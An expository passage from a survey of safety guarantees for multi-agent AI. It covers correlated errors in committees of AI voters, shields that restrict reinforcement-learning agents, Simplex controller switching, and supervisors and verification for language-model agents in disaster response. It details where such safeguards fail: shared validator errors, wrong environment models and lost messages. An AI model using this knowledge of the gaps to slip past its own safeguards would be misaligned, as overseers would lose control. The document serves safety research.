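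The formula measures how much the share of wrong votes varies from case to case. If n independent agents each err with probability ε, this share has a variance of ε(1 − ε)/n. A correlation of ρ multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which has the same effect as reducing the number of independent agents to the effective size.

It does not measure how often the majority is wrong. Consider two committees of five agents, all of them right 90 per cent of the time:

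- In the first committee, two agents chosen at random are wrong in 25 per cent of cases, and nobody is wrong in the rest.
- In the second, all five are wrong in 2.5 per cent of cases, one agent chosen at random is wrong in 37.5 per cent, and nobody is wrong in the rest.

The correlation between any two agents is one sixth in both committees, so both have an effective size of three. Yet the first committee's majority is never wrong, while the second's is wrong in 2.5 per cent of cases. Pairwise correlations don't show whether two agents err together or all five do, and the majority here is wrong only when all five err.

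The formula also averages over all the test questions. A committee's members can err almost independently on ordinary days and all make the same error in every flood. A high effective size therefore doesn't rule out shared errors, though a low one is a useful warning of them.

### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

A simple majority treats both kinds of error alike. For a bridge in a flood, a missed danger can kill people, while a false alarm only forces them to take a longer route. The town could therefore require four or five votes, instead of three, to keep the bridge open. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) studied how shared errors affect the best number of votes to require.

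Suppose that safe and dangerous bridges are equally common and that a missed danger costs 12 times as much as a false alarm. Each of the five agents is right 90 per cent of the time for both kinds of bridge, and the shared flaw again makes all five wrong in 5 per cent of cases. The following table shows the total cost for 100 safe and 100 dangerous bridges, with each false alarm costing 1.

| Errors | Votes needed to keep the bridge open | False alarms | Missed dangers | Cost |
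|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 11.1 |
| Independent | 4 of 5 | 8.15% | 0.05% | 8.7 |
| With shared flaw | 3 of 5 | 5.13% | 5.13% | 66.7 |
| With shared flaw | 4 of 5 | 7.37% | 5.00% | 67.4 |

If the agents' errors are independent, requiring four of the five to approve is better than requiring three when a missed danger is more than 9 times as bad as a false alarm. The shared flaw raises this threshold to 18 times. Requiring a fourth vote still causes more false alarms, but it prevents hardly any missed dangers, because all five agents approve the dangerous bridge when the flaw occurs. Even requiring a unanimous vote would miss 5 per cent of the dangers.

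Shared errors can also make unanimous approval weaker evidence of safety than a four-to-one vote. Suppose the flaw affects only dangerous bridges, and errors about safe bridges are independent. All five agents approve 59 per cent of safe bridges and 5 per cent of dangerous ones, so a unanimous approval is about 12 times as likely for a safe bridge. Exactly four approve 33 per cent of safe bridges but only 0.0035 per cent of dangerous ones, a ratio of about 9,500. A single dissenting vote is reassuring because it shows that the flaw hasn't affected every agent. Li and Hai prove that this can happen whenever errors are more strongly correlated in bad cases than in good ones. A rule that requires a minimum number of approvals can't use this information, because any bridge that passes with four approvals also passes with five.

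To measure real correlations, Li and Hai asked 28 language models to approve or reject 1,557 items with known answers. The items were factual claims, solutions to math problems, computer programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model voted four times on every item, once with randomness turned off and three times with it on, for a total of 174,384 votes.

Asking the same model three times was almost useless, because it nearly always repeated its errors. Models from different families did better but still had average correlations of about 0.6. These figures are not directly comparable with Kohli's ρ. Li and Hai assume that each vote depends on a hidden score and estimate the correlation between the scores, which is usually higher than the correlation between the votes. In their simplest model, an infinitely large committee with correlation r and individual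 accuracy p errs with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√r),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For agents that are right 90 per cent of the time and have a correlation of 0.6, this is 4.9 per cent. Unlimited voting would only halve the error of a single agent.

Li and Hai then used half the items to choose a voting threshold for each committee and the other half to test it. They varied how much a wrong approval counted, from a quarter to four times as much as a wrong rejection, after allowing for how common good and bad items were. Choosing the threshold using these weights, while assuming independent errors, reduced the average loss by about 13 per cent compared with a simple majority. Taking the measured correlations into account brought the total reduction to nearly 16 per cent and changed the threshold in 41 per cent of cases. Most of the gain came from using the weights, which a town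 could do without any data on correlations. Both halves of the items came from the same four sets, so the experiment doesn't show whether the thresholds would work in unfamiliar conditions.

### Consistent voters and an inconsistent result

The jury theorem concerns a single question, but most decisions depend on several connected ones. Suppose three agents agree that a district should evacuate if, and only if, the road is open and the shelter has room. They vote as follows:

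| | The road is open | The shelter has room | So evacuate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's judgments are consistent, but majorities accept both premises and reject the conclusion. If separate programs acted on the three results, one might reserve places in the shelter and another might clear the road, while a third told everyone to stay at home. This can happen even when every agent reports its judgments accurately and every message arrives. Legal scholars discovered the problem in courts with several judges, where one majority may find that a contract was valid and another that the defendant broke it, although most judges reject liability.

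List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma and prove that it isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more that must judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation. It places three conditions on the voting procedure:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every combination of rational individual judgements.
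- Anonymity: it makes no difference which agent holds which set of judgements.
- Systematicity: the result for each proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No procedure that meets all three conditions can always produce a result that is complete, consistent and deductively closed. A result is complete if, for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation, and deductively closed if the group also accepts whatever follows from the propositions it accepts.

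The table is enough to prove this for three agents. "The road is open", "the shelter has room" and "not both" each have two supporters, so by anonymity and systematicity the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is inconsistent. Rejecting all three is also inconsistent, because if the group rejects "not both", completeness requires it to accept "both", which implies that the road is open, and the group has rejected that.

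To avoid the dilemma, a group has to give up one of these requirements. The most practical option is often to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion, which gives up systematicity. In the example, the district evacuates, although two of the three agents were against it. With a third premise, such as "the buses are ready", each agent could doubt a different premise. All three would then oppose evacuation, and the district would still evacuate. The agents also have to agree on which propositions are the premises.

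Voting on the premises can still be more accurate. Suppose three agents are each right about each premise 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. If the road is open and the shelter has room, they order the evacuation in 94.5 per cent of cases by voting on the premises, but in only 90.5 per cent by voting on the conclusion. If the shelter has room but the road is closed, they send people onto it in 2.7 per cent of cases by voting on the premises and 2.3 per cent by voting on the conclusion. The better procedure therefore depends again on how harmful it is to miss a safe evacuation compared with ordering an unsafe one.

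List and Pettit also consider other ways to avoid the problem. One agent could have the final say, but this gives up anonymity and makes the whole system depend on that agent. Discussion might also bring the agents' views closer together. If the agents can be ordered in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side, an odd-sized group's majority judgements match those of the middle agent and are therefore consistent. But no rule can ensure that discussion will produce such an ordering.

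The group could also leave some questions undecided. With k questions, its decisions are always consistent if each requires more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. The evacuation involves three questions, so each answer would need more than two thirds of the votes. None of the answers in the table has that many, so the group would decide nothing while the water was rising.

### What a vote can guarantee

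The accuracy of the individual agents is not enough to show that voting helps. If five agents are each right 90 per cent of the time, their majority could be wrong in as many as one case in six, which is more often than any single agent. This worst case occurs if exactly three agents are wrong whenever any agent is.

A worst-case guarantee is possible if at most two of the five programs can be wrong on any permitted input, because the other three then always form a correct majority. Engineers would have to prove that limit, for example by verifying three of the programs against the same correct specification. The vote would protect against errors in the other two, but most of the guarantee would come from the proofs.

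Without such a limit, a vote can carry only a probabilistic guarantee. The most direct evidence for that guarantee is how often more than half of the agents are wrong on the same case. If a committee makes no errors in N independent test cases, its error rate is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence, so supporting a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 cases without an error. Knight and Leveson note that the US Federal Aviation Administration's requirement for critical aircraft systems means, in practice, no more than one failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure.

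The test cases must also resemble those in which the public will depend on the vote. If 1 per cent of cases are floods and the committee is wrong in half of the floods, they add only half a percentage point to its overall error rate. A town therefore needs a separate error rate for floods, including those in which a sensor has failed or the map is out of date. The town may have records of only a few dozen real floods, and simulated floods can leave out the conditions that cause the agents to fail together.

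A check that uses different evidence may then help more than additional votes. Aksu shows that such a check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by β/α, where β is the probability that it accepts a correct answer and α the probability that it accepts a wrong one. For the five agents with the old map, a check that accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones would reduce the error rate from 5.1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent among the answers it accepts. This holds only if the check's errors are independent of the committee's. Someone who goes to look at the bridge might provide such a check, but a sixth agent with the same map would not.

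## Learning agents held to safe actions by shields

Agents that learn by trial and error are harder to test than committees of AI models, because further training can change what they do. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, gets a numerical reward for the results, and gradually favours the actions that earned the most. Subtracting reward for accidents makes accidents rarer but doesn't rule them out.

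A shield is a program that lets a learning agent take only actions after which it can still stay safe. Designers compute the shield in advance from a specification and a model of the agent's surroundings, so the safety guarantee doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

### A shield for a flooded street

Suppose a delivery robot moves on a grid with two rows of four cells. Row A is dry pavement. Row B, just south of it, is a flooded street with an open drain in cell B4. A railing separates the rows everywhere except between A1 and B1. Each turn, the robot moves one cell or stays put. If it is then in the street, the water carries it zero, one or two cells east, but never past B4. The specification is that the robot must never enter the drain.

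The designer treats this as a game against the water. The robot wins if it stays out of the drain forever, whatever the water does. The computation works backwards from the drain:

1. B4 is lost, because the robot is in the drain.
2. B3 is lost. If the robot stays there, the water can carry it one cell into the drain. If it moves west to B2, the water can carry it two cells.
3. B2 is lost. If the robot moves west to B1, the water can carry it to B3, which is already lost. Staying or moving east is worse.
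4. B1 is not lost, because the robot can go north to A1, where the water can't reach it.

The pavement is safe too, so another round removes no more cells and the computation stops. The shield permits every action that leads to a remaining cell whatever the water does:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (pavement) | Stay, east | West, stay, east | West, stay, east | West, stay |
| B (street) | North | Lost | Lost | Drain |

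The invariant is that the robot is in one of the five remaining cells. A simpler filter that blocked only moves that could reach the drain in the same turn would not be enough. It would let the robot step from A1 into the street, because the water can carry the robot no further than B3 in that turn. But the robot has no safe move from B3.

This is a worst-case guarantee, so it holds however often the water carries the robot two cells.

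### Two robots and one free cell

A shield has to consider 64 combinations of positions for two robots on this grid, and more than a billion for ten. A central shield also has to know where every robot is and tell each one what it may do before any of them moves, and it can do neither if the radio network fails.

Giving each robot its own shield avoids the communication but can cause a loss of coordination. Suppose robot 1 is in A1, robot 2 is in A3, and A2, the cell between them, is free. Each robot can stay or enter A2. Of the four combinations, a central shield would forbid only the one in which both enter. If each local shield permits every action that occurs in some safe combination, both robots may enter A2 and collide. If it permits only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, neither can ever enter. Adalat and colleagues illustrate this problem with two agents that choose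 0 or 1.

### The limits of automation

Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can, in general, turn a specification into suitable local controllers for agents that receive different information. A specification can require such agents to write out, step by step, the run of an arbitrary computer program, so that suitable controllers exist only if the program eventually stops. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it stops. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) cites this result as a reason to expect that finding local shields directly is hard and perhaps sometimes undecidable.

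Planning is difficult even for a limited number of steps. The standard model for a team whose members each see only part of the situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (2016), a survey, attributes it to Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein (2002) and counts it among the most general multi-agent models. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint plan is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even with two agents, so no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

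The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and makes one of two possible observations after each step. A plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations, and over five steps there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 such sequences. One agent therefore has 2³¹ possible plans, or about two billion. Two agents have more than four billion billion possible pairs of plans. A sixth step raises the number for a single agent to 2⁶³.

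Restrictions can make these problems manageable. Pnueli and Rosner found that an algorithm exists if information flows in one direction along a chain of agents, although its running time can still be enormous. If each controller has a fixed amount of memory, there are finitely many combinations of controllers, and a computer can in principle check them all. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) note that the best plan generally needs infinite memory when each agent sees only part of the system, and they use controllers without memory. Shields also avoid part of the difficulty because they only exclude unsafe actions, and the learning agents search for good ones.

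### Cutting up a central shield

Melcer and colleagues start with a central shield and split it into local shields. If no central shield exists, no set of local shields can exist either. For each situation, their algorithm picks one safe combination of actions and then tries to add more actions for each agent in turn. It accepts an action only if every combination that action would allow is safe.

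In the example, the algorithm could start by allowing both robots only to stay. It can then allow robot 1 to enter A2, because robot 2 can only stay. After that, it cannot also allow robot 2 to enter, because both might enter at once. Robot 1 therefore has the right of way, but robot 2 would have it if the algorithm had checked robot 2 first.

Each local shield must also track the situation without knowing what the other agents did. Suppose several agents each control a water valve. They can measure the flow through every valve but can't see which valves are open. If water sometimes fails to flow through an open valve, an agent can't tell that valve from a closed one. The algorithm therefore also excludes actions that would leave an agent uncertain about the shield's next state.

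Melcer and colleagues proved that the resulting local shields are as safe as the central one. They tested them with two agents that had to swap places on a grid. Each agent had five actions, so there were 25 combinations. The central shield permitted 23.30 of these on average and the local shields 22.07, so the agents lost little freedom. Splitting the central shield took less than 30 seconds.

In another test, the agents had momentum but could observe only their relative positions. Agents without a shield violated the specification 115.7 times on average in 100 test runs from random starting positions. Agents with local shields never violated it, because the shields inferred the momentum from successive positions. The shielded agents also earned more than twice as much reward as the unshielded ones.

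The method requires all agents to observe the same safety-relevant facts, such as the relative positions of both robots. It still needs the central shield, whose size usually grows exponentially with the number of agents. Even for two agents on the grid, the shield had 71,130 states before Melcer and colleagues simplified it.

### A line of cars, proved from back to front

Brorholt and colleagues use assume-guarantee reasoning to compute a separate shield for each agent, which avoids the central shield. Their main example is a line of ten cars, numbered from back to front. Learning agents control cars 1 to 9, and the environment controls car 10, which can do anything the model allows. Each agent observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. Once a second, it chooses to brake at 2 m/s², coast or accelerate at 2 m/s². Every gap must stay above zero and below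 200 metres.

Suppose each car must keep a safe distance from the car ahead. A shield can guarantee this for car 1, but no shield can for car 2. Car 1 might hit car 2 from behind, and car 2 can't prevent this even if it can observe car 1. In the model, a crash stops both cars, so car 2 then can't keep a safe distance from car 3, which may reverse into it or drive away.

The solution is to prove the guarantees in order, starting with the rearmost car. Car 1 has nobody behind it, so its shield can guarantee, without assuming anything about the other agents, that it never hits car 2. Car 2's shield can then be built on the assumption that car 1 won't hit it, and so on up to car 9. Starting with car 9 would fail because there would be no guarantee yet that car 8 won't hit it. Each car relies only on guarantees that are already proved, so the argument isn't circular. Car 2 has no protection of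 its own against car 1, so it depends entirely on car 1 having a working shield.

Suppose car 1 is following car 2, both at the model's top speed of 20 m/s, and car 1 coasts for one second just as car 2 starts to brake. If car 1 then brakes too, it remains 2 m/s faster than car 2 until car 2 reaches the model's lowest speed, 10 m/s in reverse. By the time car 1 also reaches that speed, the gap has shrunk by 30 metres. Car 1's shield must therefore forbid coasting at 20 m/s unless the gap is more than 30 metres.

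Local shields took far less time to compute than a central one. After 12 hours, Brorholt and colleagues had computed less than 3 per cent of a central shield for only three cars, and they stopped. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the corresponding local one took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, a local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents could use the same one.

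The shields also make learning easier. No car has to account for the one behind it, so each agent's results depend only on the cars ahead, and the agents can learn one after another from front to back, the opposite of the order of proof. Brorholt and colleagues scored the agents by their total distance from the car ahead, so lower is better. Cars that chose at random among the permitted actions scored 71,871, and the trained cars got down to 26,435 with no safety violations. The best cars trained without shields, using a standard method called MAPPO, scored 16,854, but they drove very close together and risked crashing.

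The method also worked for a chemical plant with ten storage tanks that supply each other. A tank near the end of the chain can guarantee its deliveries only if the tanks before it never run dry, so the proofs follow the direction of flow. Computing the local shields took less than a second. But in both examples, people had to find the right guarantee for each agent, which Brorholt and colleagues describe as an art.

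### Obligations that depend on each other

The proofs can't always be done in order, because two agents may each need a promise from the other. The joint check by Adalat and colleagues covers such cases. A computer first confirms that the obligations imply the common specification. It then works backwards, as in the flooded street, and removes every situation in which the agents have no local choices that meet all the obligations however those choices are combined. If the starting situation remains, the set of obligations becomes a certified contract.

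In one example, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through to a goal. Until the runner reaches the goal, it must always have a way back. If the runner's shield has to allow for the others leaving their plates at any moment, it can never let the runner enter a doorway. With a contract that requires the others to stay on their plates, the runner can cross. In three of the six test environments, including this one, dividing the specification in the ordinary way produced no usable local shields.

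The computer also searches for contracts, though only among short formulas. It certified 22 of 12,001 combinations of obligations for a line of cars, and 390 of 4,097 for a task where agents lift objects together. During training, another program tries the certified contracts and favours those that bring the team the most reward. This program can't make the team unsafe, because every contract it can choose has already passed the check.

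This guarantee has conditions that would matter in an emergency. The model must be finite and exact in every respect that affects safety. Agents may change contracts only between training runs, when they return to a starting situation that the new contract covers. A rescue team can't start again in the middle of a flood, so before changing contracts it would have to check that the new one covers its current situation. If a robot holding a door breaks down, the runner may be trapped behind it, even if the runner's own shield works correctly.

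### Agents with a limited view

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) covers agents that see only their immediate surroundings and can't communicate. Each agent's local shield lists every situation consistent with what the agent has observed so far, and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. An agent that sees less has a longer list, so its shield permits fewer actions.

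Agents can sometimes stay safe even when they see nothing. In one example, two blind agents must reach their targets without colliding. The designer gives them a fixed sequence of safe positions, which each agent can follow just by counting its steps.

For more general cases, Yang and Yoshida compared a cautious shield with the most permissive one their method could produce. The following results are for a 16-cell grid with nine cells blocked, where the agents chose randomly among the permitted actions.

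| Agents | Range of view | Shield | Collision | No safe action left | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 cells | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 cells | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 0 cells | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | None | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 cell | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 cell | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
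| 3 | 2 cells | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

Both shields prevented all collisions, but the cautious one often did so by making the agents stand still. It restricted them so much that trained agents did only slightly better than random ones. The permissive shield let far more agents arrive, but with a short range of view it often could not guarantee that any action was safe. The table lists these cases separately from collisions, so the zeros in the collision column don't mean that every run was safe to the end.

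### Switching to a verified controller

While a shield filters individual actions, the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for single controllers, replaces the whole controller. An advanced controller, which may be an unverified learning program, normally makes the decisions. A simple baseline controller, which has a proof of safety, serves as the backup. A verified decision module switches to the baseline controller before the system can reach a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe.

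*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives every agent its own copy of all three parts. In the paper's main example, 15 robots move as a flock and must stay at least 2 units apart. Each can brake at 5 units per second squared. If two robots approach each other at a combined speed v, they need v²/20 units to stop, so the situation is recoverable if the gap is at least 2 + v²/20.

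At the maximum combined speed of 5, this is 3.25 units. The decision modules check the gap ten times a second, and the robots can get 0.5 units closer between checks, so the modules must switch to the baseline controller by the time the gap narrows to 3.75 units. To avoid constant switching, they return control to the advanced controller only when the margin is several times larger.

Even if two robots can't agree on a manoeuvre, their combined braking must be enough to keep them safe. Mehmood and colleagues divide this requirement equally, so that the pair is safe if each robot does its half. The equal split gives the robots less freedom, since one can't brake less even when the other brakes more, but neither needs to know what the other is planning.

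The robots provably never collide if they are all identical, use this architecture, measure their neighbours' positions and speeds accurately, and start in a recoverable situation. The baseline controller must also be able to find an action that does its share for all neighbours at once, which is harder when a robot has neighbours on several sides. In a 50-second simulation, the advanced controllers alone let robots get too close several times before the flock settled after about 40 seconds. With the decision modules, no robot got too close, and the flock settled after about 18 seconds. The baseline controllers were in charge only 2.47 per cent of the time.

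Switching between controllers can itself cause problems. When Mehmood and colleagues used the same architecture to limit the voltage in a small simulated power grid, the voltage stayed within bounds but jumped at each change of controller. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) identifies two main problems with Simplex: these abrupt transitions and the difficulty of finding a switching rule that balances safety and performance. It proposes mixing the two controllers' outputs in gradually changing proportions. However, the mixture needs its own safety proof, because if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, their average drives straight into it.

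### Driving according to the radio coverage

An agent that relies on messages can also adapt to how well they are getting through. In *Real-Time Coordination of Mobile Autonomous Entities*, Bouroche (2007) explains that if a vehicle approaching a junction asks whether anyone is there and gets no answer, it cannot tell whether the junction is empty or the message was lost.

Bouroche's method, Comhordú, assumes a communication system that tells each vehicle how large an area its messages currently reach. An ambulance sends warnings ahead, and every car has agreed in advance to clear the way within two seconds of receiving one. In a second version, a car that can't do so must reply within one second. If the ambulance knows that its warning reached every car within the necessary distance and it receives no reply in that time, it can safely assume that they will all clear the way.

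The necessary distance grows with speed. For the version with replies, it was 73.8 metres for speeds up to 50 km/h and 221.4 metres for speeds up to 100 km/h. The ambulance slows down when the coverage shrinks and stops if the coverage is too small even for 50 km/h. Unlike the quotas for the flood shelter, this method needs communication for safety too, because the ambulance must get a prompt and correct report when coverage is lost. The simulated system gave that report within half a second.

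Bouroche tested the two versions in more than 640 simulations, in which the ambulance met over 13,000 cars and never hit one. Bouroche did not formally prove the method correct. The ambulance's average speed fell as communication got worse, so in a disaster that knocks out radio masts, patients would wait longer.

The method also needs at least one side to have a fail-safe mode, a behaviour that is safe whatever the other side does. For the ambulance, this is standing still. For a pedestrian crossing in the same thesis, it is a green light for cars. The light turned red for cars only after confirming that none was within 156 metres, so pedestrians waited longer as traffic increased. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so it has no comparable fail-safe mode.

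### When no safe action is left

All these guarantees depend on the model. Suppose the designers of the robot's shield had measured the water on an ordinary day, when it never carried anything more than one cell. The same computation would then have classified B2 and B3 as safe, because a robot in B3 could always hold its position by moving west. In a flood, a robot obeying this shield could enter the street, reach B3, move west as the shield requires, and still be carried two cells into the drain.

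Such mistakes are easy to make. Melcer and colleagues modeled only small grid environments, yet they wrote several versions of their models, each with subtle but serious bugs, before they had accurate ones. If the nine cars in Brorholt and colleagues' study share one shield, a single error in its braking model could cause all of them to fail.

A correct shield can still have no safe action to allow if the agent enters a state the proof excluded, for instance because someone puts the robot down in B3. The theorem no longer applies there, so the designers have to decide separately what should happen. A shield that blocks every unsafe action would leave the robot where it is. If the water is equally likely to carry the robot zero, one or two cells, staying leads to the drain two times out of three, and moving west only one time out of three. Choosing the least dangerous action requires probabilities,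 which the shield's worst-case calculation left out.

Standing still often satisfies the safety specification but harms others, as when driverless taxis blocked streets in San Francisco. Designers can sometimes prevent this by adding a limit that an idle agent would break. The 200-metre limit in the line of cars does this, because a car that stands still while the one ahead drives off will eventually exceed it. But a stricter specification may be impossible to meet. If the front car could drive faster than all the others, no shield could keep the gap below 200 metres, and the computation would remove every situation as lost. The designers would learn before deployment that they have to change the cars or relax the requirement.

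## AI agents in disaster response and city services: the proposed frameworks

Researchers have computed shields for small grids, lines of cars and chains of storage tanks, where a few numbers are enough to describe everything that matters for safety. A city in a disaster is much harder to describe. Thousands of people report fires, trapped neighbours and flooded roads in ordinary language, and the fire service, the ambulance service and the traffic authority each act on part of this information. Agents based on large language models could read the reports, decide which are urgent, send crews and reroute traffic for several agencies at once.

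Suppose a caller reports water on the ring road. A triage agent passes the report to a traffic agent, which diverts cars onto Mill Street. A dispatch agent has just sent two ambulances down Mill Street because it was empty. Both decisions are reasonable, but the ambulances end up in a traffic jam.

One way to catch such conflicts is to have a person approve every action. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which five language-model agents control drones for uses such as search and rescue. One agent splits an operator's command into tasks, and the others handle schedules, maps, drone movements and summaries. Conventional programs do the calculations, and the operator must confirm every drone action. The prototype has worked in live demonstrations, but nobody has proved anything about it. An operator can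 also confirm only a limited number of actions a minute, as Waymo's remote staff found in San Francisco. Other researchers have therefore proposed more automatic safeguards, which differ in how much their authors proved, how much they only measured, and what they assumed.

### Semantic Fusion: a shared memory in slices

Zaichyk (2026), in *Semantic Fusion*, has agents coordinate through a shared memory instead of negotiating with each other. An ontology, which is a formal vocabulary with rules, defines what the memory may contain. Each agent has a slice of this vocabulary that it may read and write, and keeps its own copy of the matching entries. An update then takes four steps:

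1. An agent proposes a change based on its copy, such as "survivor found in zone 12".
2. A validator checks the change against the ontology and rejects it if it breaks a rule.
3. If the change passes, the agent records it and notifies only those agents whose slices include the entry.
4. Those agents fetch the change, check it again and update their own copies.

No central computer has to hold the whole memory, which can exist purely as a mathematical object for the proofs.

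The main theorem concerns a stuttering bisimulation, a relation between two systems in which each can match the other's steps if pauses don't count. Under the theorem, each agent's copy goes through the same states as its slice of the global memory, though perhaps later. If the entry for a bridge changes from "open" to "closed" and back, every agent with that entry eventually sees the same sequence. A rule such as "a closed bridge never reopens without an inspection" therefore holds in the agent's copy if it holds in the global memory. A deadline met in the global memory may still be missed in the agent's copy, because the theorem puts no limit on the delay.

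A second theorem works in the opposite direction. If the slices together cover the ontology and every agent's history satisfies a safety property, the global memory satisfies it too. However, the detailed proof covers only properties that lie entirely within one agent's slice, so it does not cover the flood shelter's limit, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 60, if each dispatcher sees only its own number.

Putting all three numbers in every dispatcher's slice doesn't solve the problem, because three updates of 40 people can all pass validation at once if each copy still shows an empty shelter. Zaichyk proves by induction that the memory always obeys the ontology, since it starts out consistent and every update is valid. The proof works only if separately valid updates can't conflict, the condition Bailis and colleagues identified for databases. The deterministic version of the framework assumes that the second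 check, in step 4, never fails, but that check is the one that would detect the shelter conflict.

A consistent memory can still be false, since "Bridge 3 is open" may be a valid entry while the bridge is under water. The theorems cover what the agents record, and Zaichyk acknowledges that they don't cover how well the agents behave.

### When many messages fail together

The bisimulation theorem assumes that every relevant update eventually arrives and that agents merge each update exactly once, in the order the updates were made. Another theorem allows for lost messages. It assumes that each notification arrives with probability at least ρ, that each entry gets a new update with probability at least η at each step, and that these events are independent. An agent then receives an update to a given entry, on average, at least once every 1/(ρη) steps. For example, if half of all notifications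 arrive and an entry changes in one step out of ten, the agent receives an update to that entry every 20 steps on average.

Zaichyk states this result as convergence to the global memory with probability 1. But as long as the entries keep changing, the next lost notification makes the agent's copy out of date again, so there is no guarantee that the copy is up to date when the agent must act.

The assumption that a disaster is most likely to break is that notifications fail independently. If they do, and each gets through 90 per cent of the time, an agent misses ten in a row only once in ten billion cases. But if all ten pass through a radio mast that loses power in one flood out of twenty, the agent misses them all in at least that share of floods, and so does every other agent that depends on the mast. The theorem also requires entries to keep changing. A bridge collapse may produce only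 one update, and an agent that misses it may never get another. Zaichyk suggests periodic refresh messages, which would fix this once the mast is working again.

If the validators are imperfect, their errors must also be independent. If three agents check each update, and each independently accepts an invalid one 2 per cent of the time, an invalid update gets through at most eight times in a million. If all three use the same language model and share its mistakes, the rate could be as high as 2 per cent.

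Zaichyk also simulated a rescue operation with 250 agents and 11,325 updates. The agents accepted no invalid updates, rejected three that Zaichyk had inserted, and kept a consistent memory after two agents disappeared. They followed simple scripts and did not use language models. The survivors were only entries that search agents created at random in 30 per cent of the zones they visited. The simulation confirms that the program does what the theory predicts, but it can't show whether such agents would find real survivors.

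### SORA-ATMAS: a supervisor for three agents

In *SORA-ATMAS*, Antuley, Siddiqui and colleagues write that if a city accepts every decision that passes an agent's own threshold, it has "no formal assurance" that the decisions together serve public safety, particularly in an emergency. They add a supervising program called SORA, but don't supply a proof of safety.

Three agents use conventional machine-learning models to forecast the weather, count vehicles and detect fires on camera. Three language models (GPT-4.1 nano, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1) then each rate the risk of the situation and the trustworthiness of the agent from 0 to 1. SORA calculates its own reference ratings, selects one model's output and sends corrections to the others. Its basic rule is to deny a proposal if trust is below 0.60, restrict it if risk is above 0.70, and otherwise approve it. Other rules connect the agents.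 For example, traffic can be rerouted only under validated weather conditions. Blockchains keep a hard-to-alter record of proposals and decisions.

The main measured result is a fall of about 35 per cent in average error, meaning the distance between the models' ratings and SORA's own reference ratings. For example, if a model rates risk at 0.9 and trust at 0.5, while SORA's ratings are 0.7 and 0.6, the error is the average of the two differences, 0.15. SORA's feedback rule applies half of the correction, which brings the ratings to 0.8 and 0.55 and the error to 0.075. The error would fall in the same way if SORA's ratings were wrong. The 35 per cent fall therefore measures closer agreement with SORA, which may or may not lead to better decisions for the city.

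In the test with three agents, the system handled 13.8 to 17.2 requests a second, and SORA added a delay of less than a tenth of a second. The figures for larger systems are projections. SORA makes the final decision on every proposal, so an agent that loses contact with it must wait or act without approval.

Formal checking could have caught a gap in the rules. Read literally, they call for a flood advisory if risk is above 0.60 and trust is below 0.65, but SORA accepts a weather rating only if trust is at least 0.60. A highly trusted agent that reports a severe flood would therefore not trigger the advisory, although another rule might still escalate the case. A program that searched all combinations of risk and trust would find this immediately.

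### A rescue team checked in every state

Konios and Goncharov, in *Designing and Verifying Computational Models for Human-agent Teamwork in Future Cities*, did run such a check. Their rescue team consists of drones that look for trapped people, robots that clear debris and a police agent that assigns tasks. They modelled the teamwork as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places such as "civilian detected" and "path cleared". A program then examined the reachable arrangements of tokens and confirmed nine properties, including:

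- The team never reaches a deadlock.
- Negotiation never commits the same resource twice.
- Every robot with an assignment eventually reaches its site.
- Every civilian whose location is known and whose path is clear eventually gets out.

These properties are proved only for the net. If a real robot can run out of power on the way and the net has no step for that, the third property does not hold in practice.

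The team also tested the drones and robots in the RoboCup Rescue Simulator, which models earthquakes and fires in cities. On a map of Kobe, drones found more than 80 per cent of trapped civilians in the central districts within ten time steps, compared with about 40 per cent for ground police alone. Across the scenarios, detection of civilians was 35 per cent faster than with manual coordination, and evacuation was 20 per cent more efficient.

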